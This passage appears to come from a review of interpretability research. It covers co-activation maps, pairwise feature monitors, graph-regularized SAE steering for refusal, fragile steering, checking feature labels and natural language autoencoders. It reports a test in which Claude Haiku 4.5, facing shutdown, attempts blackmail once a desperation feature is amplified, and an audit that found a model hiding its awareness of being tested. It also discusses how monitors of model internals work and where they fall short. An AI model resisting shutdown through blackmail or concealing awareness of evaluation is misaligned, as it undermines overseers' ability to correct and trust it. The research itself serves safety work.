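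That is a modest gain on a small test. The comparison also left out connections ranked by weight alone, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from co-activation.

A correlation map is a useful first step when researchers have thousands of candidate features and no particular pair in mind. It is a poor way to rule pairs out, because it would not show the change from A to C or many links between different tokens. Researchers who already suspect a pair, such as a harm feature and a refusal feature, can go straight to the intervention.

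### Monitoring pairs of features

An ordinary linear monitor adds up weighted activations and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. A monitor that reads pairs adds their products:

$$s=w_0+\sum_i w_i f_i+\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}f_if_j$$

*Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) proposes polynomial classifiers that extend linear monitors with products of two or more activations. The aim is to spend more computation on difficult inputs.

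Many monitors don't need products of features. Suppose the harm and refusal features are each either 0 or 1, and the monitor should flag requests where harm is on and refusal is off. The difference $f_{\text{harm}}-f_{\text{refusal}}$ is 1 in that case and at most 0 in every other, so a linear monitor is enough. A linear monitor would fail if it had to flag every request where exactly one of the two features is on, but adding a product term would solve that.

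Including products of features in a monitor also requires more training data. A linear monitor of 100 features has 100 weights to learn, and including the product of every pair adds 4,950 more. Assogba and colleagues' collection contains 2,424 distinct prompts, about half the number of pairs. Restricting the monitor to a few pairs chosen in advance would reduce the data needed.

*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2025) provides indirect evidence on how much pairs of features can add. Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 features on OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second network to predict what the SAE had missed from the features it had found. The second network removed 23.4% of the SAE's error. Products of features supplied only 4.5% of this correction, and weighted sums supplied the rest. A version that trained the two networks together relied somewhat more on products. The test measured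 reconstruction on ordinary Wikipedia text, so products could still matter more for detecting rare behaviour.

Products also differ from correlations in that they show whether two features are active together now, whereas a correlation describes many tokens. Suppose two features normally correlate at 0.6 and a monitor has to detect a drop to 0.3. To catch 90% of such drops with one false alarm per thousand texts, it needs about 133 independent tokens by the usual formula. If each feature's activation correlates at 0.7 from one token to the next, it needs about 390. Sparse features would require far more. The monitor might suit the long transcripts of an AI agent, but it could not check a single short request.

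Zheng and colleagues' probe for true and false answers is still the strongest evidence for reading correlations, although differences in wording may explain some of its advantage.

Any new monitor also has to beat simpler ones. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual neurons as detectors without further training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A monitor of feature pairs would also need labelled examples, so the fair comparison is with those classifiers.

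### Steering with a co-activation graph

The clearest practical gain from co-activation so far is in steering. Yeon, Cinus and colleagues, in *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (ICML 2026), argue that refusal is spread across the model's activity, whereas standard SAE training treats features as independent. They build a graph of neurons that tend to be active together and use it to smooth the SAE's decoder directions. For a direction $d$ with one entry per neuron, a smoothness penalty of this type has the form

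$$\sum_{m<n}A_{mn}\,(d_m-d_n)^2$$

where $A_{mn}$ is the strength of the link between neurons $m$ and $n$. If two neurons with a link of strength 1 have entries of 0.8 and 0.2, they add 0.36 to the penalty. If both entries are 0.5, they add nothing. Training therefore favours directions that treat co-active neurons alike. While the model runs, two gates decide when to apply the resulting directions.

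Adding the graph to an otherwise identical pipeline improved Llama-3-8B's score for selective refusal, which means refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The score rose by 20.1 points on JailbreakBench and 16.8 on HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests. Yeon and colleagues report that the method also works on Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4 models.

However, the graph is fixed. Smoothing happens during training, and the same directions apply to every prompt, whether or not a jailbreak has changed which neurons are active together. The gates can turn the steering on and off, but they don't update the graph. The gains are therefore good evidence that average co-activation contains useful information about refusal, but they aren't evidence that changes in co-activation do too.

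Even the first conclusion needs another control, because smoothing could help regardless of which graph is used. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports that a small penalty on the size of an SAE's weights, without using a graph, roughly doubled steering success in Pythia-70M. Comparing the original graph with a randomly rewired one that has the same link strengths would show how much the actual pattern of co-activation matters. To test whether context matters, researchers could build one graph from ordinary prompts and another from jailbreaks, train an SAE with each, and compare the two SAEs on new jailbreaks.

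*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* found that amplifying SAE refusal features made a model more resistant to jailbreaks but lowered its performance on general benchmarks. Gates could limit this damage if they reliably prevent steering on harmless prompts, and Yeon and colleagues report that performance on harmless tasks held up.

Whether SAEs are the right tool for steering remains disputed. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that they can outperform simple baselines. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) found less encouraging results outside language. Researchers trying 15 SAEs picked the features that best tracked a known mechanism. Steering with these features always beat steering in a random direction, but it beat using the simple difference between two averages in only two of the 15 SAEs. Results varied by up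 to 18.4 points between SAEs that differed only in their random starting point. A feature that correlates well with a mechanism may therefore give little control over it.

### How fragile steering is

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's demonstrations of feature steering with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. They reproduced the basic results. A coffee feature in layer 18 activated on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. With a steering coefficient of 2, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

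The outcome of steering depended on the layer, the strength and the context. Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it had little effect. The useful strength also varied between features. The coffee feature needed a coefficient of 2, one for sadness needed 10, and one for phrases like "would have" needed 15. These are selected examples, so they show that steering can be fragile but not how often it fails.

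Part of the sensitivity to context may come from how they steered. They describe adding a multiple of the feature's output to that output. If they do this separately for each token, a coefficient of 2 raises an activation of 5 to 15 but leaves an activation of 0 unchanged, so the same settings would produce different interventions in different contexts. Setting the feature to the same $h$ everywhere, as in the test above, avoids this.

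### Checking labels in unusual contexts

Ronge and colleagues also found feature labels that fail outside the usual contexts. A feature labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences fired just as readily on a photographer's exposure settings. Another was labelled "references to coffee" but also fired on "coffin". When this feature was steered strongly in the negative direction, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin" in a sentence about a funeral. The feature seems to represent the letters "coff" rather than the drink.

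Labels usually come from a small number of texts, which can easily leave out a less common meaning. If 5% of the texts that activate the exposure feature are about photography, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none of them. Researchers often use the texts that activate a feature most strongly, which may be even less varied.

Correlation maps could help researchers check feature labels with little effort. The exposure feature should fire alongside features for chemicals and injuries in safety manuals, and alongside features for cameras and light in photography guides. When the features that fire alongside a given feature change this much, a researcher can read texts from both contexts and correct the label if necessary. The label may still be right, because the same concept can occur with different concepts in different subjects. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether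 the shift comes from the model or only from the text, and false alarms waste only some reading time.

A feature's effects on later features can reveal differences that don't show up in example texts. Goel and colleagues compared several features related to desperation in a test where Claude Haiku 4.5 learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to blackmail the person responsible. Only one feature had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Amplifying that feature made the model attempt blackmail, and amplifying the others did not.

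### Competition from methods that produce text

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain models' mechanisms completely. It now concentrates more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to its December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes it more important to monitor their internal activity. Lindsey says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

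Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems and measuring progress on them.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced one of the text-based methods, the natural language autoencoder. One language model describes an activation vector in words, and a second tries to rebuild the vector from the description. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt vector closely matches the original. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions helped reveal cases where the model recognised that it was being tested but didn't say so.

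Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* points out that trained researchers still have to interpret the output of SAEs and attribution graphs. The same is true of a correlation map with millions of links, so an auditor with limited time has good reason to start with text descriptions. But the autoencoders are trained to reconstruct activity accurately, not to describe it truthfully, and a fluent description can be wrong. In Donnelly and colleagues' test of unspoken evaluation awareness, one of two methods that put activity into words did somewhat better than a linear probe, and the other did slightly worse.

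These methods also describe one activation vector at a time. A description might mention both danger and refusal, but it cannot show that the two are less correlated under a jailbreak than in ordinary requests. Measuring that still requires comparing many prompts.
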